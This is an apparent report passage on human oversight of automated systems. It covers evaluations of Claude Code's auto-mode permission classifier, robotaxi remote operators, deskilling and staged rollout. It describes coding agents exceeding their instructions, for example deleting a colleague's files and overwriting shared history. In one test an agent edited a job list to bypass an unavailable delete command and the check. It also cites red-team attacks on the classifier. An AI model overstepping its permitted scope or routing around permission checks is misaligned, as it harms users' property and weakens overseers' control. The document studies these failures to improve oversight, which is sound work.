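Without the classifier, the person's catch rate would be 13.6%, and review would be worth its cost above about $6,100. With the classifier, the same 30 seconds of review are worth about one twenty-fourth as much.

The $146,000 threshold is only a rough estimate because it depends on six blocked commands. With so few, the extra catch rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%, which would put the threshold between about $67,000 and $400,000. The assumed harm rate matters just as much. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the threshold would be ten times higher.

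Most commands on a programmer's own computer couldn't do nearly that much damage, but one that wipes a company's live customer database could. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and the calculation supports this advice. The possible loss is greater, and people may also do better reviewing a few important commands than clicking through hundreds.

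Suppose that an engineer reviews only commands that affect live systems, and that 1 in 50 of these is harmful. The engineer spends five minutes on each command, at a cost of $8.33, and catches half of the harmful ones that the classifier misses. Review then costs less than the losses it prevents if a harmful command causes an average loss of more than about $7,600. All of these inputs are assumptions except the classifier's miss rate. The most important assumption is the share the engineer catches, and the tester study can't support it because nobody in that study was carefully reviewing a few selected commands.

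Some users already work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer, uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, because his colleagues would see a tactless comment before he could take it back.

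### How often the classifier misses

Anthropic was more cautious in its March post than in its August announcement. The 17% miss rate came from 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might decide to overwrite the code's shared history. The request covers work on the pull request but doesn't give permission to overwrite that history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In August it found that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure. These findings are compatible because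 the August tests compared the classifier with typical rather than careful human review.

Adversarial tests gave these rates:

- The classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data.
- After improvements, its miss rate on attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.
- None of 720 attacks by the testing company Trajectory Labs succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The rate was 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

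Anthropic commissioned the last test and worked with Apollo on the second. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve things. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on attacks.

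### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

The first independent test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting out-of-date files. They made many of the requests vague on purpose, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The jobs and files the agent was supposed to leave alone had very similar names to the ones it was supposed to remove.

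The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them on things outside the permitted set. Auto mode, the automated check, let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked about 20% of the permitted actions. It made little difference to the share of tasks that the agent completed safely, which was 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never examined. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual delete command, it often edited the list instead, and auto mode allows most edits in the project folder without a check. Anthropic allows this because programmers can review and reverse such edits later, which makes sense for source code but less so for a file that controls a running system. These edits made up 93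 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were out of bounds. The classifier missed 64 of the 91 out-of-bounds actions that did reach it, or 70.3%.

Ji and colleagues emphasise that their figures and Anthropic's 17% aren't comparable. Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which an agent did something that a person later recognised as wrong. The stress test concentrates on the boundary between permitted and forbidden targets, where mistakes are most likely. Neither result shows what share of harmful actions a typical user should expect the classifier to miss.

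In a later study of the same tasks, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 out-of-bounds actions, or 54%, and wrongly blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Codex missed 93% of out-of-bounds actions and Qwen Code missed 80%.

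Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that a checker could not have found in the user's request or in the results of earlier commands. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying whose. The agent chose some that belonged to a colleague, and the checker approved. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the checker about this limit.

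Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request. Yang and colleagues' analysis shows that it doesn't for most of these actions, so many of the "misses" are failures to guess an unstated rule. This partly excuses the classifier, but the colleague's files are still gone, and real users often leave such rules unstated.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying which part of the system, whose property and which project the agent could touch. They had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks from 42% to 2%. (The 67% is higher than the earlier 54% because the classifier doesn't always reach the same verdict twice. On the same 24 actions it missed 13, 10 and 16 in three runs.)

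The results so far vary mainly with the kind of action and with what the user had said:

| Actions tested | Number | Missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous planted commands | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic, August |
| Real cases of an agent going too far | 52 | 17% | Anthropic, March |
| Vague requests, all out-of-bounds actions | 142 | 81% | Ji and colleagues |
| Vague requests, only actions the classifier examined | 91 | 70% | Ji and colleagues |
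| Vague requests, newer version | 24 | 54% | Yang and colleagues |
| The same 24 actions with the limits stated | 24 | 8% | Yang and colleagues |

Using a stronger model as the checker reduced misses but increased false blocks, so both rates are needed to judge a checker. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checking model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

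### What the user knows

None of these tests on vague requests measured how well people would do, so they don't show that a person would beat the classifier. A tired user might approve the deletion of a colleague's files too. But unlike the classifier, the user knows what they meant by the request.

This makes a second look by a person more valuable. Suppose that the classifier misses 54% of harmful actions, as it did on the vague requests, and that an attentive user who knows which files belong to whom would catch half of those. With the same assumed harm rate and review cost as before, review would be worthwhile if a harmful action cost more than about $3,100, instead of $146,000. The 50% catch rate is again a guess, and it would be too high for someone on their fiftieth prompt of the day.

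It is probably better to get this knowledge from the user at the start. When Yang and colleagues ran all 128 tasks again with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of the tasks correctly, up from 25%. Adding one sentence from the user improved results more than any change to the checker, and it required one decision instead of dozens. The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that users are willing to exercise judgment at that point.

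But the researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. A real user will forget some. A company can write down the permanent limits, such as never touching another team's files, and leave the user to add those specific to the task.

Even complete limits don't help if the classifier can't tell what a command affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number. The owner's name appears only in the results of an earlier search, which Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive. Yang and colleagues tested this with nine AI models in a common checking procedure. With the limits stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-bounds job cancellations when they couldn't see earlier results and 4% when they could.

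Giving the classifier all those results would also expose it to any hostile text in them. Claude Code has a narrower option. A company's own software can attach a note to a result, and the classifier reads the note. The company could use the note to tell the classifier only who owns each job.

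## The work left to people, and how to staff it

When software decides most cases, people still set its goals and limits, decide the cases it escalates, audit its decisions, and take over when it fails. Each job needs different information and allows a different amount of time. Escalated cases and failures tend to arrive in bursts, so a team that copes easily on an ordinary day may be far too small during a burst.

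### What each job needs

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines software that AI models write, defend and test, and which of the remaining human tasks another machine could do. Different models and conventional checking tools can catch many errors. But an automated check can only compare the software with a specification, so someone has to decide what the specification should require. People also remain accountable for the result, because current rules don't let them transfer accountability to a machine. And someone outside the system needs the power to stop it in case all its internal checks fail.

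| Job | What the person needs to know | Typical time available |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | What the organisation wants, and what past mistakes cost | Days or weeks |
| Deciding escalated cases | What the machine has detected, why it stopped, and its options | Seconds or minutes |
| Auditing afterwards | The full record, including rejected options | Hours or days |
| Taking over after failure | The machine's current state, what still works, and how to do the task by hand | Seconds in a moving car, perhaps hours in a slow industrial process |

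People who set limits have time to consult colleagues and should do so, because a bad limit affects every later decision. There is usually no time for this when a case is escalated, so the system has to send a question that the person deciding can answer quickly.

Robotaxi companies do this in different ways. In 2026 the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey published letters from several of them. Motional writes that its car stops safely, describes the situation and proposes a plan. The remote worker approves the plan or suggests another path, and the car checks that the path is safe before moving.

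That last check can fail. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a car from Waymo, another robotaxi company. After a remote worker gave it incorrect information, the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestions.

Auditors have more time, but they need records detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. May Mobility, another self-driving company, records its remote workers' screens and searches its database for sessions they could have handled better. It then turns those sessions into training simulations.

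An audit should also check whether a reviewer shares the system's blind spots. Ghanem's measure divides the reviewer's miss rate on the system's errors by their miss rate on errors that someone else planted. If a reviewer misses 30% of the system's errors but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and the reviewer is a much weaker safeguard than the planted errors alone suggest. Automation bias is one possible cause of a high ratio.

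A person taking over needs the most information in the least time. A robotaxi can make this easier by stopping first. Tesla lets remote operators drive a stopped car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but nobody had used it outside training by February 2026. If remote help fails, someone has to go to the car.

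### How many machines one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can look after at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as

fan-out = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time spent on it) + 1

The added one is the machine the person is working on while the others run. If a robot can run unattended for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can look after six. An ordinary car can't be left alone at all, so its fan-out is one.

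Engineers can raise fan-out by making the machine more independent or by making each interaction shorter, but improving one can worsen the other. A robot that runs for hours on instructions written in formal logic may take so long to instruct that its operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lets people leave it alone for longer, but it then gets less done.

The formula usually gives too high a number. Olsen and Wood found this in *Fan-out* when they first measured how long simulated robots could run unattended. In actual use, people stepped in before that time was up because they saw a robot heading for a dead end. People also gave robots shorter tasks than necessary because they didn't trust them to solve small problems.

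Olsen and Wood divide the time a person spends on each robot into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and remembering takes longer when their situations differ. The time per robot therefore rises as the group grows, although the simple formula treats it as fixed.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap between the two, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robot's abilities would allow. In the paper's experiment, the two most common models both overestimated fan-out, so a manager should treat the formula's answer as an upper limit.

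### How busy a pool of operators gets

Robotaxi companies don't give each remote worker a fixed set of cars. A car's request goes to whoever is free, and that person then returns to the pool. The average load on the pool is

load = requests per hour × handling time in hours ÷ number of operators

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles and 10 operators, and each request takes 30 seconds. One operator can handle 120 requests an hour, so all 10 can handle 1,200.

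| Requests per vehicle per hour | Total requests per hour | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 42% | About 1% of requests have to wait |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 92% | About 72% wait, and the average delay is 26 seconds |
| 10 | 10,000 | 833% | The backlog grows by 8,800 an hour |

The waiting times in the first two rows come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other. At 92% load the operators keep up on average, but most cars have to wait, so a manager shouldn't aim to keep operators busy all the time.

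Calculating fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can handle, leads to the same result for the quiet day. A vehicle that needs 30 seconds of help every two hours can be left alone for the other 7,170 seconds, so its fan-out is 240. The company has 100 vehicles per operator, which is 42% of that limit. If each vehicle makes 10 requests an hour, the fan-out falls to 12.

A backlog can't grow by 8,800 an hour for long if every car stops until it gets an answer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The operators would free 1,200 cars an hour, and each car would drive for six minutes on average before stopping again, so the fleet would settle at about 120 cars moving and 880 standing still. If requests then fell back to 0.5 per vehicle per hour, the operators would take about an hour to clear the queue.

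Staffing for the worst hour would take at least 84 operators, more than eight times as many as the company has. But requests that surge together often have the same cause, so one decision may resolve them all. If 900 cars send requests to check whether a traffic light is out, someone could confirm the power cut once and send the answer to the whole fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may also send a remote worker a request to confirm that this is the safest choice.

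Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. A backlog built up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a March 2026 hearing by city supervisors that at least three Waymo cars had hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

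People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders removed at least two cars themselves. This work needs its own staff, because a crew has to drive through the same traffic jam. If each retrieval took 45 minutes, 63 of them would keep ten crews busy for almost five hours.

The county authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the 1,500 figure may include some cars more than once.

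Waymo suspended its service that evening and told its cars to pull over and park. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had heard that some cars were blocking emergency vehicles and had called the company's chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road immediately. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Nobody outside Waymo can calculate how overloaded its remote workers were. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour. A thousand cars in San Francisco would use all of that capacity if each sent 8.4 requests an hour, even if no car elsewhere needed help.

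This is only a rough guide, because Waymo hasn't published its handling times, and each request must go to someone with the right training. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a person answers, but it and the six other companies he asked refused to say how many requests their cars send. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote workers to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

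The length of the queue mattered far more than the speed of the connection. Waymo reports a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A one-minute wait for a free worker is 200 times as long as the 300-millisecond round trip to an American centre.

### Asking people less often

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It had introduced these requests out of caution, when its service was smaller. After the outage, it began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also told the supervisors that it had set up a system to deal with the most urgent problems first and had increased training for the staff who answer its emergency hotline.

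This is probably the right change for dark signals. If people nearly always confirm the car's plan, each request adds delay and very little information. But the argument depends on how often remote workers corrected the car, which Waymo hasn't published. If they stopped even a few dangerous crossings, the cars now need another way to avoid such crossings.

Critics wanted Waymo to prepare for a wider range of emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that the outage was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, suggested that the company hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

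Soon after the outage, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the wireless network might have failed, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the last explanation best, though it doesn't rule out the others.

Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering help requests in the order they arrive would work badly here, because the car at the front of a jam may have sent its request last. A person or program has to look at the whole street and decide which car should move first.

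Smith's broader objection is to what a car does while it waits. Companies say that a car in difficulty will reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping. Smith wants the industry's definition of that term to set a minimum standard, so that stopping in a busy lane where a human driver wouldn't stop no longer qualifies. A long queue would be much less dangerous if a car could always get out of the way by itself.

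### What regulators have done since

California approved new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026, with some taking effect at once and others over the following months. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically close an emergency area to self-driving vehicles, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The rules also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override and to report cars that become immobilised.

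The state's summary mentions licensing and training for remote staff, but no minimum number. A response-time limit may work better than a fixed ratio of staff to cars, because the right ratio depends on how often cars need help. But the limit has to be met during emergencies, when slow responses matter most, and a yearly average would hide them.

Waymo cars caused trouble again on 4 July 2026, adding to the gridlock when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Lurie told the state that manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed". He asked for a working override and for proof that the cars can handle large incidents. Some cars had run out of battery and needed towing, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho,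 2026), so answering requests faster would not have been enough.

Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency workers. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, issued a public warning, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. In its letter to developers, NHTSA said it had documented driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances and firefighters.

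In August, California's utilities commission still approved Waymo's expansion across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In November, the state restricted Waymo's freeway driving because of a separate problem, after multiple incidents (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

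### Why people are often unready to take over

Having enough operators doesn't help if they can't take over when the machine fails. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) uses examples from industrial control rooms to explain why operators can fail at this. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over in an emergency, and automation makes both jobs harder.

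People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. The operator also has to judge whether the automation is working, although the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. If the automation decides faster or uses more data than a person can follow, the operator can only check whether the result looks reasonable.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An operator who hasn't controlled a chemical plant by hand for a year will be slower and clumsier, and an emergency is a bad time to relearn. Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. Operators get the least practice with the most reliable systems, which may therefore need the most spending on training.

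Even a skilled operator may lack situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. For example, someone who has just come to a ship's bridge has to find out about a vessel approaching from the left, which a person who had been steering for an hour would already know about.

In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using specialists' knowledge, and then made the system fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. This slowness after a period of automation is called the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*.

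How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can read the answer without thinking through the alternatives, as they would have to if they were choosing it themselves.

A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found that the arrangement that works best in normal operation can be the worst when the automation fails. Thirty people did a simulated control task with different parts automated. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, but people who no longer carried them out themselves recovered less well after a failure. An engineer therefore has to decide how much everyday performance to give up for a better recovery, based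 on how often failures happen and how much harm they do.

Remote workers in a robotaxi pool begin every request with no situation awareness because they haven't been watching the car. They can manage this if the car has stopped somewhere safe and sends a clear account of its situation. But they couldn't understand the situation in time to prevent an imminent crash, which is why Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

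### Evidence of lost skill among doctors

Software that helps doctors find growths during a colonoscopy may also make them worse at finding growths without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using such software. It compared only colonoscopies done without the software, in the months before and after its introduction.

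Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The result is more worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so part of the drop could have come from something else that changed over the same months, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were. The study also covered only a few months, so it can't show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice.

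The result also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because it leaves out colonoscopies done with AI. A clinic that always uses the software might still find more adenomas than before. The loss matters if the software breaks down, a doctor moves to a clinic without it, or patients depend on the doctor to notice what the software missed.

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

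*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents such as coding assistants. The paper argues that overseers have to follow a long stream of plans, commands and results that arrives faster than anyone can read it, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over time they do less of the underlying work themselves and become less able to judge it.

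The paper adds a danger that Bainbridge's control rooms didn't have. Developers often use people's approvals to train the next version of a system. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for sounding confident. The agents' output would then be easier to approve without thinking, and oversight would get worse again.

This chain of events is plausible, but the evidence for some steps is much stronger than for others. Research on automation supports the claim that people lose awareness and skill. The evidence about AI agents is newer and includes programmers' descriptions of their own work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that is quite different from supervising an agent. They describe the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

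Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still running. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, because they might learn to check a few important points well instead of trying to follow everything.

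Skill loss is also harmless if nobody will need the skill again. Few people who use a calculator need to be good at long division. A company should therefore decide which tasks its staff will still have to do or judge, and protect the skills those tasks require.

### Practice, rotation and pauses

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend combining several. Their paper includes no tests of these remedies on people who oversee AI agents, so a company that adopts one should measure whether it works.

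Regular practice without AI is the most direct answer to lost skill, but it can mean missed diagnoses. If AI raised adenoma detection by 14.4 percentage points, as in the colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, a doctor who did one colonoscopy in ten without it would find adenomas in about 1.4 fewer patients per 100 than if they always used it. Practicing on recorded cases or simulators would avoid those misses, provided the skill carries over to real patients.

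Rotation helps with skill only if people rotate into work they do by hand. Moving someone from one monitoring screen to another may relieve boredom, but it gives them no practice. May Mobility gives its remote workers a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which may keep them alert but can't replace experience they never had.

Pooling cases from many cars is a cheaper way to give people practice. A driver might go years without a serious collision, but a team that handles collisions for thousands of cars will see them much more often. Waymo already sends its most complex cases to a specialist team. But one large emergency can overwhelm the whole team at once, so it should also practise for surges.

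Deliberate pauses make people think before they approve an action. An overseer might have to write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind. These pauses should reduce automation bias, although early research suggests that people dislike systems that use them.

Pauses also use up operators' time. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, adding a 30-second pause to every request would raise the operators' load on a quiet day from 42% to 83%. Adding the pause to only the riskiest 5% of requests would raise the load to 44%. On the day of the power cut, even short pauses on routine confirmations would have left more cars stopped in the road.

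Testing overseers with planted errors can show a company whether these measures are working. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining, but they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to punish people. It takes about 100 planted errors to estimate the share a team catches to within roughly 10 percentage points, so the test is practical for a team but too slow to detect one person's lapse in attention over an afternoon.

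If the catch rate stays low despite practice and a lighter workload, the company shouldn't rely on human takeover as its main protection. It would do better to spend the money on a machine that can reach a safe state alone. A robotaxi at a dark junction, for example, would clear the junction and park at the kerb before requesting help.

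## Introducing the change so that operators accept it

Operators can defeat an automation project by switching the system off, or they can trust it too much and fail to step in when it goes wrong. Introducing the system in stages reduces both risks. Operators see how it performs before they depend on it, and engineers learn how often it fails at a stage when a person can still correct it.

### Four stages

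| Stage | What happens | Evidence for moving on | Reasons to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The system records what it would do while the operator works as before | Reviewers judge its choices at least as good as the operator's, including in unusual conditions | The software or equipment changes, so testing has to start again |
| Advice | The system recommends and the operator decides | Operators rarely need to correct it, and spot checks find few errors in the advice they accepted | Operators follow bad advice, or new conditions make the advice worse |
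| Action unless vetoed | The system acts after a delay unless the operator stops it | Few vetoes prevent any harm, and operators still catch planted errors | A harmful action gets through, or operators stop catching planted errors |
| Action alone within limits | The system acts at once, but only inside a set range | A long record without harm justifies wider limits | The system causes harm, or conditions move outside those tested |

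Silent running is safe because the system's choices have no effect, but this also limits what engineers can learn. If the system would have shut off a pump, for example, they can't observe how the plant would have responded. Agreement with the operator doesn't prove that the system is accurate. When the two disagree, the operator may have made the mistake, so a reviewer should judge both choices without knowing which one was the operator's.

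Once operators start following advice, engineers can see its real effects. But operators now have to read the advice as well as do their old job, and automation bias may lead them to accept it when it's wrong. Engineers should therefore check all the advice that operators reject and a sample of what they accept.

The veto stage works only if the delay is long enough for slow operators to respond. A month without vetoes could mean that the system made no mistakes or that nobody was watching, and planting errors is the simplest way to find out which. After that, the company can let the system act alone on choices that are easy to undo, and widen the limits as its record grows.

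Before each stage begins, managers should write down what would justify going back to an earlier one. After six good months, a manager who has already cut the night shift will be tempted to explain away a bad incident. Going back also requires operators who can still do the job. Earth Observing-1's engineers gave its software control in similar steps, and they involved scientists in the design so that later missions would want to use the software.

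### How many clean trials are enough

Engineers can use the *rule of three* to plan how long a stage should last. If n trials pass without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

A failure doesn't put the target out of reach, but it raises the number of trials:

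| Failures seen | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

In *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025) tested a method for pulling aircraft out of dives, and it succeeded in 499 of 500 simulations. From that result, engineers could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 0.95%, and only for dives like those simulated.

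The rule makes several assumptions, and real trials often break them:

- **The trials are independent.** A cooling system that acts every five minutes completes 3,000 cycles in just over ten days. But neighbouring cycles have almost the same weather and workload, so ten mild days in April test little more than one situation.
- **The trials resemble real use.** A system that fails only in heatwaves would pass that April test.
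- **The failure rate stays the same.** New software needs a new count, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't affect the result.
- **Someone notices every failure.** If reviewers miss half of the failures, a clean record proves only half as much.
- **Engineers choose the number of trials in advance.** A system that fails once in 1,000 actions has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials. If engineers restart the count after each failure without fixing the cause, it has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

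### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google's data-centre cooling went through the advice stage in 2016. DeepMind reported that the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In a test it published, energy use fell when staff turned the recommendations on and rose when they turned them off. This is better evidence than a comparison with the year before, when the weather and the computers might have been different.

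Direct control spared the operators the chore of carrying out recommendations, which probably made it much easier to accept than a change that threatened work they valued. Gamble and Gao's 2018 account quotes an operator who valued the automated system's smaller and more frequent adjustments. Google also had two years of experience with the recommendations when it introduced direct control.

The operators kept a good deal of control. They set the constraints and could end AI control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. The system also discarded actions whose effects it predicted with low confidence.

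According to Gamble and Gao, direct control saved about 12% of the cooling energy at first and about 30% after some months, as the system learned from more data. The final figure was lower than the 40% from 2016, partly because Google gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower operating range. Operators are more likely to accept a system if its owner is willing to make that trade.

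Both figures cover cooling only. If cooling took 10% of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving would cut the total bill by 3%.

Later savings elsewhere were smaller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes live trials that Google and DeepMind ran with Trane, a maker of building equipment. The AI saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The saving depends on how well the existing controls work and how much freedom the AI has, so other companies shouldn't plan on 30%.

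### A system that takes control from a fighter pilot

Some systems can't pass through all four stages in service. A pilot diving towards a hillside has no time to consider advice or decide on a veto, and an unconscious pilot can do neither. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft in these situations. Its developers had to win pilots over mainly through its design and flight tests.

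The system prevents accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be distracted, confused about which way is up, or unconscious because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. Altunkaya and Ozkol cite research that puts the total incapacitation after such a blackout at 28 seconds. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force's research laboratory, and its *Auto GCAS* page attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

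Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery.
3. It compares this path with the nearby terrain, leaving a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
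4. If the recovery can't safely wait any longer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal.
5. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

The pilot can override the recovery at any point.

### Why avoiding the ground comes last

The designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Putting the system's purpose last makes sense once the system has real control of the aircraft.

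The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains the same priorities for an open-source version, using the example of a faulty orientation sensor. If the software can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, an attempted recovery might pull it into the ground. The system therefore switches itself off, even though this leaves the pilot unprotected.

The second priority matters because pilots can switch the system off too. Suppose one design would prevent 98% of these crashes when switched on, but interferes so often that half the pilots disable it, while another would prevent 90% and everyone leaves it on. If pilots who disable the first design are as likely to crash as those who keep it on, it prevents 49% of the crashes, while the second prevents 90%. These numbers are invented, although the designers of Auto GCAS did want it to be able to prevent 98% of past accidents.

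### Measuring when help becomes a nuisance

A nuisance activation is an automatic intervention that the operator didn't need and that interferes with the task. Earlier designers tried to prevent these by setting a minimum height above the ground. But a height comfortable in level flight may be too low to recover from a steep dive, so the Auto GCAS team measured time instead.

In 1997 flight tests run jointly with Sweden, pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify cases where a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

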